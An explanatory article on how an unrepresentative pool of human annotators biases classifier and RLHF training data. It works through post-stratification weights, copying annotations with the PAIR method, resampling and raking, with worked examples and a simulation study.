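# Weighting or copying annotations to correct an unrepresentative annotator pool before training

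## Why the make-up of a labelling pool matters

Many machine-learning systems learn from human judgments. A company that wants software to detect offensive posts pays people to label a few thousand posts, and a chatbot developer pays people to compare answers and pick the better one. The software then imitates those judgments on new text. The people who do this work are seldom representative of the public, and they may judge questions of offence, taste or value differently. Surveys have long had the same problem, because people who answer them differ from people who do not. Statisticians usually correct for this by giving more weight to answers from under-represented groups. Researchers have begun to apply the same correction to training data, by giving some labels extra weight or copying them before training.

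An annotation is one label or preference that one person gives to one item. The annotator pool is everyone whose annotations are in the training data. The target population is the people whose judgments the model should reflect, such as its users, everyone its decisions affect, or the adults of one country. A stratum is a group of annotators who share recorded characteristics, such as an age band.

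Suppose that a post mocks a politician's accent, and that the target population consists of two strata of equal size. In stratum A, 30% of people would call the post offensive, and in stratum B, 80% would, which makes 55% of the whole population. If the pool contains three A annotators for every B annotator, the share falls to 42.5%, although nobody has changed their mind or made a mistake. A developer who keeps only the majority verdict will then label the post inoffensive, even though most of the population would call it offensive.

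Training then passes the pool's verdict to the model. A classifier, the kind of program that would screen such posts, gives each item a probability of belonging to a category, and training adjusts the program until its probabilities are close to the annotations. Some developers first reduce each item's annotations to one majority label. Others train on every annotation separately, as Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did in *Annotation Sensitivity* with 3,000 tweets, for which 917 American crowdworkers had supplied 15 annotations per tweet. With separate annotations, the best-fitting prediction for an item is the share of its annotators who said yes. If that share is q, the standard training loss, −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), is smallest when the predicted probability p equals q. A soft label, a training target that records the share of annotators choosing each answer, has the same effect.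 A real classifier learns from thousands of items and will not predict exactly 42.5%, but training pulls its prediction toward the pool's figure.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. A classifier that predicts 42.5% for the post is perfectly calibrated to its pool but off by 12.5 percentage points for the population. Testing it on data from the same pool will not reveal this error.

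Chatbots also learn from annotations, in the form of preference data, which record which of two or more model answers a person preferred. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) calls such datasets "survey-like". In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns from these choices to score answers, and further training pushes the chatbot toward answers with high scores. If 55% of the population prefer one answer but only 42.5% of the pool do, the scoring model will tend to score the other answer higher, and training will push the chatbot toward it.

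Real labels can be about as fragile as the invented one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the least consistent annotators from RLHF data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This shows how much a label can depend on who is in the pool, but because they removed people for contradicting themselves, it doesn't show how much of that dependence is related to demographic groups.

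### The error for a single item

Write Pₛ for the share of the target population in stratum s and Sₛ for that stratum's share of the pool, the notation of Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. Let rₛ be the proportion of the stratum that would give the label. The pool produces the label at the rate Σ Sₛrₛ and the population would produce it at the rate Σ Pₛrₛ. Subtracting the second from the first gives

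error = Σ (Sₛ − Pₛ) × rₛ

with the sum running over all strata. For the post about the politician:

| Stratum | Population share | Pool share | Rate of "offensive" | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 75% | 30% | +7.5 points |
| B | 50% | 25% | 80% | −20 points |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | −12.5 points |

With two strata, the sum reduces to the excess of A in the pool times the gap between the groups: 0.25 × (0.30 − 0.80) = −0.125. The error is zero if either factor is zero. Survey bias similarly depends on how many people are missing and how much they differ from those who answered, according to the National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013). A low response rate is therefore poor evidence of bias on its own, and the Council cites a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between the two. Likewise, a lopsided annotator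 pool is a good reason to check whether the groups disagree, but it is weak evidence of error on its own. The formula also assumes that A annotators judge as other members of A do, which is false if labelling work attracts unusual members of A.

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* that labels should represent the population's views across items, and that nobody collects them to estimate what proportion of the public finds a given post offensive. Getting that proportion wrong for one post would do little harm. But the same pool annotates all the items. If B people generally take offence more readily, the labels for nearly every item are off in the same direction, and the model learns the shift as part of what "offensive" means.

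### Two propensities

Strata are a convenience. Each person has some propensity to take up annotation work and some propensity to give a certain label, and the general formula needs only those two quantities. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, sets it out for surveys whose respondents select themselves:

error ≈ C / ρ̄

Here C is the covariance, across the whole population, between a person's propensity to take part and that person's answer, and ρ̄ is the average propensity to take part. For annotation, the propensity to give the label replaces the answer. If 3 in 1,000 A people and 1 in 1,000 B people annotate, the covariance is −0.00025 and the average propensity is 0.002. Dividing the covariance by the average propensity gives −0.125, the same figure as in the example.

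Relying on volunteers is risky because only a tiny share of the people who could answer an open call do so. Bethlehem works out the largest error that a given participation rate allows. For a random sample in which 70% of people respond, it is 0.65 standard deviations of the answer. For a 2006 Dutch web survey that about 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to fill in, it is 8.61, about 13 times as high. An error that large is impossible on an evenly split yes/no question, so the figures only compare the two designs' exposure to error and don't predict the error in either. Self-selection can also go badly wrong in practice. In a 2005 Dutch book prize decided by open web vote, a campaign by Bible societies and others won 72% of more than 90,000 votes for a new Bible translation that was not among the nominated books.

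Eckman, Plank and Kreuter explain the mechanism with a diagram they adapted from earlier work on surveys. An annotator's characteristics affect both their propensity to take part in labelling and their propensity to assign a given label. The two propensities correlate because they depend on the same characteristics, or on characteristics that tend to go together. The result is selection bias, the error that arises because the people who annotate would label differently from those who do not. They give the example of a keen cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes. Such a person is more likely than most to accept a job marking photographs of possible bike-lane violations, and also more likely to see a violation where others see none.

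There is evidence that annotators' characteristics affect the labels they give. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite findings that age and education affect whether annotators see a Wikipedia comment as an attack, and that conservative annotators flag anti-Black language less often. They also cite two studies in which models trained on labels from different groups, such as women and men, made different predictions. They suspect that such effects are more common than the literature suggests, because many studies don't record who the annotators are.

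Removing either arrow would remove the bias. Removing the right-hand arrow means getting annotators to label more alike through fuller examples, feedback and training, which is expensive and scales poorly. For opinion questions, it also suppresses disagreement that is part of what the model should learn.

### More annotations from the same pool

Buying more annotations for a doubtful label reduces sampling error but does not correct the pool's bias. With 12 annotations drawn at random from the lopsided pool, the share who call the post offensive has a standard error of about 14 points. With 1,200, the standard error falls to 1.4 points, but the estimate converges on 42.5%, which is still 12.5 points from the population's share. A random sample of only 16 people from the target population would have a typical error of about the same size, so for this post, no number of annotations from the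 pool would typically give a more accurate estimate than those 16 people.

Large surveys have had worse errors than the one in this made-up example. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, examined a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week. In May 2021 it overstated the share of American adults with a first COVID-19 vaccine dose by 17 percentage points. They estimated that its April figure was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people. A panel that recruited from postal addresses and had about 1,000 responses per wave produced confidence intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

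*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) reports a similar result for the 2024 US presidential election. State samples of 85 to 4,222 people estimated Donald Trump's vote no more accurately than 12 to 22 random respondents would have, even though the pollster had matched the samples to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. Both studies measured the error against an official count. Annotation data seldom come with an equivalent, so the same error is easy to miss.

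### When the mix makes no difference

The make-up of the pool does not matter if all strata would give the label at the same rate. Questions with a checkable answer come close to this. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) separate tasks in which each item has one true label from tasks, such as detecting hate speech, in which the true label may differ between annotators. When an item has one true label, any other label is a mistake. They attribute such mistakes to the difficulty of the item, the lasting tendencies of the annotator and temporary causes such as fatigue.

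The make-up of the pool can still matter for such tasks. In one of their illustrations, an annotator with medical expertise repeatedly gets a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures right, while another repeatedly gets it wrong. But the sensible remedy there is to hire people who know the answer, because matching the pool to the population would add the population's errors to the labels.

Annotators' backgrounds can affect their labels even on questions that seem factual. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter cite a finding that annotators in the United States see a bird in ambiguous images more often than annotators in India do. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical diagnostic for deciding whether a dataset's task is closer to a question of fact or a matter of opinion. Preference data hardly need this diagnostic, since which of two answers is more helpful is largely a matter of opinion, and Eckman,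 Plank and Kreuter expect selection bias to have the greatest effect in RLHF.

### Who annotates

The best-known figures on annotators are old. Research from 2012 found that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, then a standard source of labels, were younger and poorer than the US population and less likely to live in the South. Of the people who labelled data for InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's annotators as largely white crowdworkers.

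Newer pools are lopsided too. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) reports that 73.6% of its annotators identified as White, 58.5% were between 25 and 44, and 86% were born in the United States or the United Kingdom. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) summarise research finding that crowdworkers in general are younger and more educated than the public, have lower incomes, and spend more time at home and alone, which demographic questionnaires do not usually measure.

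How skewed a pool is depends on what it is compared with. PRISM is a collection of conversations and ratings with details of the raters. Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse open preference dataset before their own, while *PLURAL* (2026) describes PRISM as tilted heavily toward Western countries. Both descriptions can be true because diversity and representativeness are slightly different ideals, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) observes. A pool can include a wide range of people but in the wrong proportions.

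More often, nobody outside the project can tell who the annotators were. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks in 1,603 papers on language technology and found that the papers often leave out annotators' social and demographic background. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets rarely include demographic information as detailed as PRISM's. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular commercial models, and who those workers are remains an open question. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter write that machine-learning researchers "typically don't" handle unrepresentative samples.

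A developer who wants to correct the mix can keep the existing annotations and make those from underrepresented groups count for more, either by copying them or by applying post-stratification weights, which divide a group's share of the population by its share of the pool. The developer can instead recruit a balanced panel, whose mix of groups already matches the target population. The remaining option is to train a model that estimates each group's labels separately, then combine the estimates in the population's proportions.

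## The case for weighting or copying the annotations already collected

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter propose weighting annotations the way statisticians weight surveys. Surveys often give each man's answers slightly more weight because fewer men respond. They doubt that recruiting a pool that resembles the population will work, because many people have no interest in labelling data for AI models and even survey organisations find representative samples increasingly hard to recruit. Weighting requires no new annotators and preserves the disagreements in the existing pool.

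Weighting and copying are practical because a developer can apply them to a finished dataset, which is why Eckman and colleagues describe their copying method as post-processing. Both also keep all the data, whereas the simplest way to balance a pool is to discard annotations from the larger group. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) warn in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* that such down-sampling leaves fewer examples to learn from. With 75 annotations from stratum A, 25 from stratum B and an evenly split population, down-sampling would discard 50 of the 100. They trace biased labels in some cases to unrepresentative annotators, and recommend post-stratification or retraining the annotators to correct such labels.

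The correction is also easy to inspect. A scheme with three strata has only three weights, and a critic who prefers different population figures can substitute them and retrain the model. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) point out in *balance*, a guide to Meta's survey-weighting software of the same name, that the weights depend only on who responded, so the same set works for every question. If the same people mark each post for offensive language and for hate speech, the weights need to be calculated only once.

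### From population shares to a training loss

In a dataset of n annotations, a stratum with pool share Sₛ and population share Pₛ contributes nSₛ annotations when it should contribute nPₛ. Each of them therefore needs the weight

wₛ = Pₛ / Sₛ

This is the post-stratification weight. For the post about the politician's accent, the weight is 0.50/0.75, or ⅔, for A and 0.50/0.25, or 2, for B. The weighted share who call the post offensive is 0.75 × ⅔ × 30% + 0.25 × 2 × 80% = 55%, the same as in the population.

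Training normally minimises the average loss over all annotations. The weighted version multiplies each annotation's loss by its weight:

L = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the label in annotation i, pᵢ is the model's predicted probability for the item, and ℓ is the loss for that prediction. If Lₛ is the average loss on the annotations from stratum s, the unweighted loss is Σ SₛLₛ. The weighted loss is Σ Sₛ(Pₛ/Sₛ)Lₛ, and the pool shares cancel to leave Σ PₛLₛ. On average, that is the loss the model would have had if the developer had drawn annotators from the strata in the population's proportions. *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) gives a proof of the same form for any classifier and any loss function, although its weights apply to texts and are meant to break the link between a text's demographic content and its label.

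The shares cancel whatever the annotators are like, but the result describes the population only under two conditions, which Sarig and colleagues set out for surveys. First, as with the error formula, the people in a stratum who annotate must judge like those who do not. Second, everyone in the population must have some chance of taking part, because no weight can restore a stratum with no annotations. According to *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2026), the second condition can be difficult to justify for convenience samples, in which large strata may have few participants or none. The first condition can also fail. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic bias.

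The developer needs to measure Sₛ as a group's share of the annotations rather than its share of the annotators. Surveys usually collect one answer per person to each question, but annotators often continue until they choose to stop, so some contribute far more than others. Suppose that B people are 25% of the annotators but supply 40% of the annotations. Weights based on the number of people would be 2 for B and ⅔ for the others, which would give B two-thirds of the total weight. Using B's share of the annotations gives it a weight of 0.50/0.40, or 1.25, and half of the total.

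### Weights, copies and soft labels

If the weights are whole numbers, copying each annotation as many times as its weight gives the same loss as weighting it. An annotation with weight 3 adds three times its loss to the sum, and so do three identical rows in the data file. The total weight equals the number of rows after copying, so the average loss is also the same, whatever the model predicts. In *Are sample weights normalized?*, a reply to a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Eickenberg (2017) explained weights of 1, 10 and 100 as 1, 10 and 100 copies. He added that this is exactly true for some of the library's methods and approximately true for others.

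With cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, weights and copies are also equivalent to training on a weighted soft label. Suppose that an item has several annotations, with labels yⱼ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, and with weights wⱼ that add up to W. The model gives one probability p for the item, so the terms combine:

Σ wⱼ[−yⱼ log p − (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − p)] = W[−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)]

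where q = Σ wⱼyⱼ / W is the weighted share of annotators who said yes.

Suppose 40 people annotated the post about the politician. Of the 30 from A, 9 called it offensive, and of the 10 from B, 8 did. The weighted number of yes answers is 9 × ⅔ + 8 × 2 = 22, and the weights add up to 40, so q is 0.55. A developer can replace the 40 weighted rows with a single row that has a soft label of 0.55 and a weight of 40, or multiply both weights by 1.5 and use one copy of each A annotation and three of each B annotation, which gives 33 yes answers in 60 rows, again 55%. The weighted rows, the single row and the copied rows all train the model toward the same prediction.

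The row's weight W matters when items have different numbers of annotations. Without it, a post that 3 people judged would count as much as one that 40 people judged. A developer may want that, but it's a different training objective.

The algebra extends to several categories, with one weighted share for each. It also covers preference data when the scoring model's loss is the cross-entropy of its predicted probability that a person prefers one answer to the other. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* includes such a scheme, which keeps every rater and weights each by the chance of being drawn for a representative panel. The equivalence applies to the loss on the full dataset, so a neural network trained on small batches may train differently with copies than with weights.

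### The PAIR algorithm

Eckman and colleagues call their method Population-Aligned Instance Replication, or PAIR. It turns the weights into a larger dataset in four steps:

1. Sort the annotations into strata and calculate Pₛ/Sₛ for each stratum.
2. Multiply all the weights by one constant, K.
3. Round each scaled weight to the nearest whole number.
4. Subtract one, and add that many copies of each annotation in the stratum.

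The subtraction accounts for the original annotation, which stays in the data. Survey statisticians call the result a pseudo-population, a dataset built to match the population's proportions.

In their simulation, each tweet in one of the unbalanced datasets had six annotations from type A and three from type B, while the population was evenly split. The weights were therefore 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B. Multiplying them by K = 4/3 gave 1 and 2, so the A annotations were left alone and each B annotation was copied once, for 12 rows per tweet. An earlier version of the paper, *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025), gives a rule for choosing K, which is to divide the desired number of rows by the sum of the weights. Here the nine weights add up to 9, and 12/9 is 4/3.

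The shares were convenient in that example. For a less tidy case, take 100 annotations with pool shares of 60%, 30% and 10% and population shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The weights are 0.83, 1 and 2, and the outcome depends on K:

| K | Times each annotation appears | Rows | Resulting shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 2 | 110 | 54.5%, 27.3%, 18.2% |
| 2 | 2, 2, 4 | 220 | 54.5%, 27.3%, 18.2% |
| 4 | 3, 4, 8 | 380 | 47.4%, 31.6%, 21.1% |
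| 5 | 4, 5, 10 | 490 | 49.0%, 30.6%, 20.4% |
| 6 | 5, 6, 12 | 600 | 50%, 30%, 20% |

At K = 1, the copies remove a little over half of the imbalance in the largest stratum. Raising K to 2 doubles the data without improving the match, because the smallest weight still rounds up. The match is exact at K = 6, but the dataset is then six times its original size, and each pass through it takes about six times as long. Rounding changes a scaled weight by at most 0.5, so it matters most for small weights. A scaled weight of 10 can be off by up to 5%, while a scaled weight of 1.5 that rounds to 2 is off by a third. Real census shares seldom produce whole numbers at any practical K, so a developer usually has to decide how much mismatch to accept.

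Small weights carry a worse risk. A scaled weight below 0.5 rounds to zero, and the formula then gives minus one copies, which deletes the annotation. All annotations in a stratum share one weight, so the whole stratum is deleted. For example, if a pool is 90% A and 10% B but the population is 40% A and 60% B, the weight for A is 0.44. At K = 1, the procedure would delete nine-tenths of the data and the model would train only on B. K = 4.5 avoids this and matches the population exactly, with each A annotation appearing twice and each B annotation 27 times. Eckman and colleagues mention very small weights as one reason to scale, but a developer still has to check the smallest scaled weight before copying anything.

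Eckman and colleagues copied annotations in their first study because the result is easy to interpret and reproduce. Copying also works with training software that has no setting for weights. They name direct weights as an alternative, and these need no rounding or extra storage. In their simulation, copying improved calibration for offensive language, but not for the full set of hate-speech labels.

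### Random resampling

A developer can also build the new dataset by drawing annotations at random from the original data, putting each one back after drawing it. Each annotation's chance of being drawn is proportional to its weight. In *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, Kamiran and Calders (2011) suggested sampling for learning methods that cannot use weights directly.

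Resampling handles fractional weights without rounding, and the developer can choose any size for the new dataset, but the dataset's makeup will vary by chance. In the example with three strata, each annotation from the smallest stratum has a 2% chance of selection at every draw, and each from the largest has a 0.83% chance. A new dataset of 100 rows will contain 20 from the smallest stratum on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so 15 or 25 would not be unusual. With 10,000 rows, the standard deviation of that stratum's share falls from 4 percentage points to 0.4.

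Resampling to the original size also loses data. Each annotation in the largest stratum has a 43% chance of being missed in all 100 draws. A training program that resamples for each pass through the data reduces this loss, since an annotation missed in one pass may appear in the next. The variation between samples has one use, mentioned in the earlier version of the PAIR paper, which is that a researcher can repeat the resampling to see how much the adjustment changes.

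### Raking, when the population figures come separately

Post-stratification on several characteristics requires the population share of every combination. A developer who wants to weight by age and education has to know, for example, what share of the population is under 40 with a degree, but a census table may give only separate shares for age and education. Raking, which dates from 1940, needs only the separate shares. It adjusts the weights to match the population on the first characteristic, then on the next, and repeats the cycle until all the shares are close to their targets.

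Suppose 100 annotations come from the four groups below. Each cell shows the number of annotations, followed by an arrow and their total weight after raking.

| | Degree | No degree | Pool share | Population share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 40 → 13.7 | 30 → 26.3 | 70% | 40% |
| 40 and over | 20 → 26.3 | 10 → 33.7 | 30% | 60% |
| Pool share | 60% | 40% | | |
| Population share | 40% | 60% | | |

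To match the ages, the procedure multiplies the upper row by 40/70 and the lower row by 60/30. The ages are then right, but graduates have 62.9% of the weight instead of 40%. Scaling the two columns corrects that but raises the under-40s' share to 42.2%. Another round brings that share to within 0.1 points of its target, and further rounds remove the remaining error. Each cell's weight is its final total divided by its number of annotations. The weights run from 0.34 for young graduates to 3.37 for older people without degrees.

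The row and column totals now match the population, but the cells may not. Raking preserves the pool's odds ratio between age and education, and in this pool graduates are more common among the older annotators. If young people are the better educated in the population, it might consist of 20% young graduates, 20% young people without degrees, 20% older graduates and 40% older people without degrees. These shares match every total in the table, yet raking gives young graduates only 13.7%. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against using raked weights to draw conclusions about a subgroup such as young adults when the joint shares are available. They also warn that the order of adjustment can leave some characteristics under-corrected.

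Raking has an advantage when some combinations are rare, because it relies on the totals rather than on each small cell. *SCARFACE* (2026), a dataset on Italian agriculture, uses ordinary post-stratification where its sample of farms covers every combination of size and specialisation, and provides a raking-type procedure for gaps in the sample. But raking can't fill an empty cell, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. The cell's share goes to others in the same row and column, so the annotators in those cells stand in for people who may judge differently.

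### Weights for the pool and weights for each item

The weights so far divide a stratum's share of the population by its share of the whole dataset. A developer can instead calculate them for each item, dividing by the stratum's share of that item's annotations. In the PAIR simulation the choice made no difference, because every tweet in the corrected dataset had the same mix of annotators, which real projects can rarely arrange.

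Suppose a post has 12 annotations, 11 from group A and one from group B, in a pool where B supplies a quarter of the annotations on average. The pool-level weights are ⅔ for A and 2 for B, which give B 21% of the weight on this post. Item-level weights of 0.55 and 6 raise B to the correct 50%. But one person then determines half of the label, and a careless click would move it by 50 points. Item-level weights correct for chance differences in who saw which post, but they are much more uneven, which reduces precision.

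Item-level weights also fail when an item has no annotation from some stratum, because the formula then divides by zero. If stratum B supplies a quarter of the annotations and assignment is random, about 3% of posts with 12 annotations will have none from B. With three annotations per post, the figure is 42%. Item-level weighting is impossible with only one annotation per item.

Pool-level weights still work in these cases, but only across the dataset as a whole. The label for a post that only A people saw will reflect A's views, but other posts will have more B annotations than average, so a model that learns from thousands of similar posts receives the right balance overall. If the label itself has to be right, for instance because the post will be a test item, the developer can obtain the missing annotation or merge B with a stratum that tends to judge similarly. Rescaling the remaining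 weights is easier, but the developer then assumes that the missing people would have answered like the weighted average of those present.

All of this depends on assigning items to annotators independently of their strata. Suppose that half the posts concern politics and half concern sport. A people supply 95% of the annotations on politics and 55% of those on sport, which averages 75%, so the pool-level weights are ⅔ and 2 as before. Suppose also that 30% of A and 80% of B would call any of these posts offensive:

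| Topic | B's share of the weight | "Offensive", unweighted | "Offensive", weighted | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 14% | 32.5% | 36.8% | 55% |
| Sport | 71% | 52.5% | 65.5% | 55% |

Across the whole dataset, A and B each have exactly half the weight, so checking the totals would reveal no problem. But the politics labels are still 18 points too low, and the sport labels, which were nearly right before the correction, are now more than 10 points too high. A model trained on these data would learn that posts about sport are more offensive than posts about politics, even though everyone in this example judges the two topics alike.

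Kamiran and Calders describe a similar problem among researchers who interview patients. Each researcher visits hospitals in one region, and if the one covering Eindhoven is quick to diagnose anxiety, patients there will appear more anxious than patients elsewhere. The same problem can arise when annotators pick their own tasks or a platform sends certain items to certain countries. Random assignment prevents it. Once the annotations are collected, a developer who has recorded each item's topic can calculate separate weights for each topic, which in this example would give B a weight of 10 on politics and 1.1 on sport.

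### A majority vote destroys the information

Weighting cannot correct a dataset that records only the majority label for each item, because that label cannot be assigned to any one stratum. In the example with 40 annotations, 17 people called the post offensive and 23 did not, so the majority label is "not offensive". Weighting the annotations before the vote would have produced a 55% majority for "offensive".

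Publishing the vote count as well doesn't solve the problem. Another post could have the same result, 17 against 23, with all 17 yes answers from A and none from B. Its weighted share of yes answers would be 17 × ⅔ / 40, or 28%. The two posts have identical counts, but the population would call the first offensive and clearly reject that label for the second. To correct the data, a developer needs each annotation along with its annotator's stratum, or at least a separate count for each stratum.

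A majority vote after weighting gives the right verdict in this example but hides how close the vote was. The soft label of 0.55 keeps that information for the model.

### An older method with a similar name

Machine-learning researchers may know "reweighing" as a fairness technique. Kamiran and Calders proposed it for data such as hiring records, where the concern is discrimination against the people described in the data. Each record receives the weight

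w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

where all the probabilities come from the dataset itself. One of their tables lists five men, of whom four got the job, and five women, of whom two did. The formula gives the successful women a weight of 1.5 and the successful men 0.75, while the unsuccessful women receive 0.67 and the unsuccessful man 2. The weighted success rate is then 60% for both sexes.

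Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that PAIR draws on this work, but PAIR balances the characteristics of annotators. Post-stratification also calculates weights from population figures outside the dataset, without using the label, whereas Kamiran and Calders use the label and no outside figures.

Warnings about the older method therefore do not automatically apply to post-stratification. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, tested the older method on simulated data with accurate labels, in which one group had a higher rate of the predicted outcome, such as an illness. When that group was a minority, the share of its cases that the model missed rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The harm arose because the weights pushed the two groups toward equal rates when the real rates differed.

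Applying the same formula to annotators would defeat the purpose of the correction. It would make A and B appear to call posts offensive equally often and leave the overall rate for the post about the politician at the pool's 42.5%. Each "offensive" annotation from B would get a weight of 0.53 instead of the 2 that post-stratification gives it.

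## What the PAIR simulation found

Eckman and colleagues used a simulation to test how much an unrepresentative annotator pool harms a model and whether copying annotations with PAIR repairs the harm. Because they invented the population, they knew how it would judge every tweet, which a developer with real annotators doesn't know.

### Two invented types of annotator

The simulation starts from the 3,000 tweets of Kern and colleagues, each with 15 yes/no annotations for offensive language and 15 for hate speech. Eckman and colleagues drew 12 of the 15 at random and calculated p, the share of the 12 who said yes. They then replaced the real annotators with two invented types, A and B, each making up half of the population. Type A people say yes with probability p − β and type B people with p + β. The simulation sets any probability below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

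Each experiment in the PAIR simulation covers six values of β, from 0.05 to 0.30. The two types of annotator differ by twice β, so the gap between them runs from 10 to 60 percentage points. A 60-point gap is very large for two halves of one population. A 10-point gap is not much larger than the difference a change in screen design can produce. When Kern and colleagues changed only the layout of the task, such as whether both questions shared a screen, the share of hate-speech annotations varied from 26.8% to 33.5%.

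For each β, Eckman and colleagues built a representative dataset by drawing six A and six B annotations per tweet. They then randomly deleted three B annotations per tweet to make an unbalanced dataset. They made two more datasets from the unbalanced one, the first by adding three new A annotations per tweet and the second by copying the three remaining B annotations.

The four datasets are presented as training conditions, but they also allow a comparison of remedies. A developer who has six A and three B annotations per tweet can leave them alone, copy the B annotations, pay for three new ones from B, or pay for three more from whoever is easiest to recruit, here A. The expected share of yes answers follows from the design. With six A annotations at p − β and three B annotations at p + β, it is p − 6β/9 + 3β/9, or p − β/3. With nine A and three B, it is p − 9β/12 + 3β/12, or p − β/2.

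| Dataset | What the developer does | Expected share of yes | Error at β = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6A + 3B | Nothing | p − β/3 | −10 points |
| 6A + 3B, B copied | Copies three B annotations | p | 0 |
| 6A + 6B | Collects three new B annotations | p | 0 |
| 9A + 3B | Collects three more A annotations | p − β/2 | −15 points |

Buying more A annotations increases the error by half. The 9A + 3B dataset is also a useful control because it has as many rows as the copied and representative datasets. If the copied data do better, the number of rows can't be the reason.

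Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, on 2,000 tweets. They used another 500 tweets to monitor training and kept 500 for the test. Each annotation was a separate training example. They trained separate models for offensive language and hate speech, and repeated each training run with five random seeds, numbers that determine the random parts of training.

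### Offensive language

The main measure in the revised paper is mean calibration bias, the absolute difference between the model's average predicted probability over all the test tweets and the average of p. Copying worked on this measure, since models trained on the copied data had almost the same error as models trained on the representative data, and their error did not grow with β. Both lopsided datasets produced larger errors, which grew with β.

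The sizes of the errors also fit the formula, allowing for the fact that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. The formula gives 0.15 for the 9A + 3B data at the largest β, while the highest mark on the chart's scale is 0.12. The formula assumes that the types differ by 2β, which is false for tweets near the limits. If none of the 12 annotators called a tweet offensive, A's probability can't fall below 0, so the types differ by only β, and the distance between the 9A + 3B data and the representative data shrinks from β/2 to β/4. The offensive-language shares are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the overall error should be between 0.075 and 0.15.

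Eckman and colleagues also report F1, an accuracy score that combines the proportion of flagged tweets that were flagged correctly with the proportion of tweets the model flagged among those that should have been flagged. F1 fell as β grew but hardly differed between the four datasets, as expected of a score based on yes/no classifications. If the cutoff is 50% and a model's probabilities all drop by 10 points, the classification changes for a tweet that was at 55% but not for one that was at 30% or 90%. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a shift that affects nearly every prediction.

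### A corrected measure

The calibration result needs a qualification because the charts use a different measure from the one the paper first described. In the August 2025 text, Eckman and colleagues defined "absolute calibration bias" as the average distance between the model's prediction for each tweet and that tweet's p. Narjes Tahaei, whom they thank in the revised version, then found that the reported figures had instead been calculated by comparing the overall average prediction with the overall average p.

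Eckman and colleagues kept the figures, corrected the name and formula, and put results for the original measure in an appendix. The revised paper is in the ACL Anthology, the online library of the Association for Computational Linguistics. According to the library's policy, *Requesting Corrections*, a revision replaces the original and typically does not point out its errors, but this paper's acknowledgments explain the correction.

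A model can do well on one of the two measures and badly on the other. Suppose that 20% of people would call one tweet offensive and 80% would call another offensive. A model that predicts 50% for both has a mean calibration bias of zero, although each prediction is wrong by 30 points. A model that predicts 80% for the first and 20% for the second also has a mean bias of zero, although each prediction is wrong by 60 points.

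The appendix covers only offensive language, and its results are less favourable to copying. The tweet-by-tweet error rises with β, on a scale marked from 0.12 to 0.24. Eckman and colleagues write that the pattern closely resembles the one for F1, where the datasets hardly differed. They argue that a higher β pushes the simulated shares toward 0 and 1, so that the distance "mechanically shrinks", which is hard to reconcile with the rising error.

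The limits at 0 and 1 offer a better explanation. Take β = 0.30, one tweet that none of the original annotators called offensive and one that all of them did. If a model learned its training data perfectly, it would predict the following:

| Dataset | Prediction when p = 0% | Prediction when p = 100% | Average error per tweet | Error in the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6A + 6B, or 6A + 3B with B copied | 15% | 85% | 15 points | 0 points |
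| 6A + 3B | 10% | 80% | 15 points | 5 points |
| 9A + 3B | 7.5% | 77.5% | 15 points | 7.5 points |

The error per tweet is β/2 whichever dataset the model learned from. In the representative data, the errors on the two tweets have opposite signs and cancel in the overall average, but in the lopsided data they don't fully cancel.

For tweets in the middle of the range, the lopsided data should still give worse predictions, but the model's ordinary errors partly hide the difference. If those errors are normally distributed around zero and average 12 points in size, lowering every prediction by 10 points raises the average size only to about 14.5.

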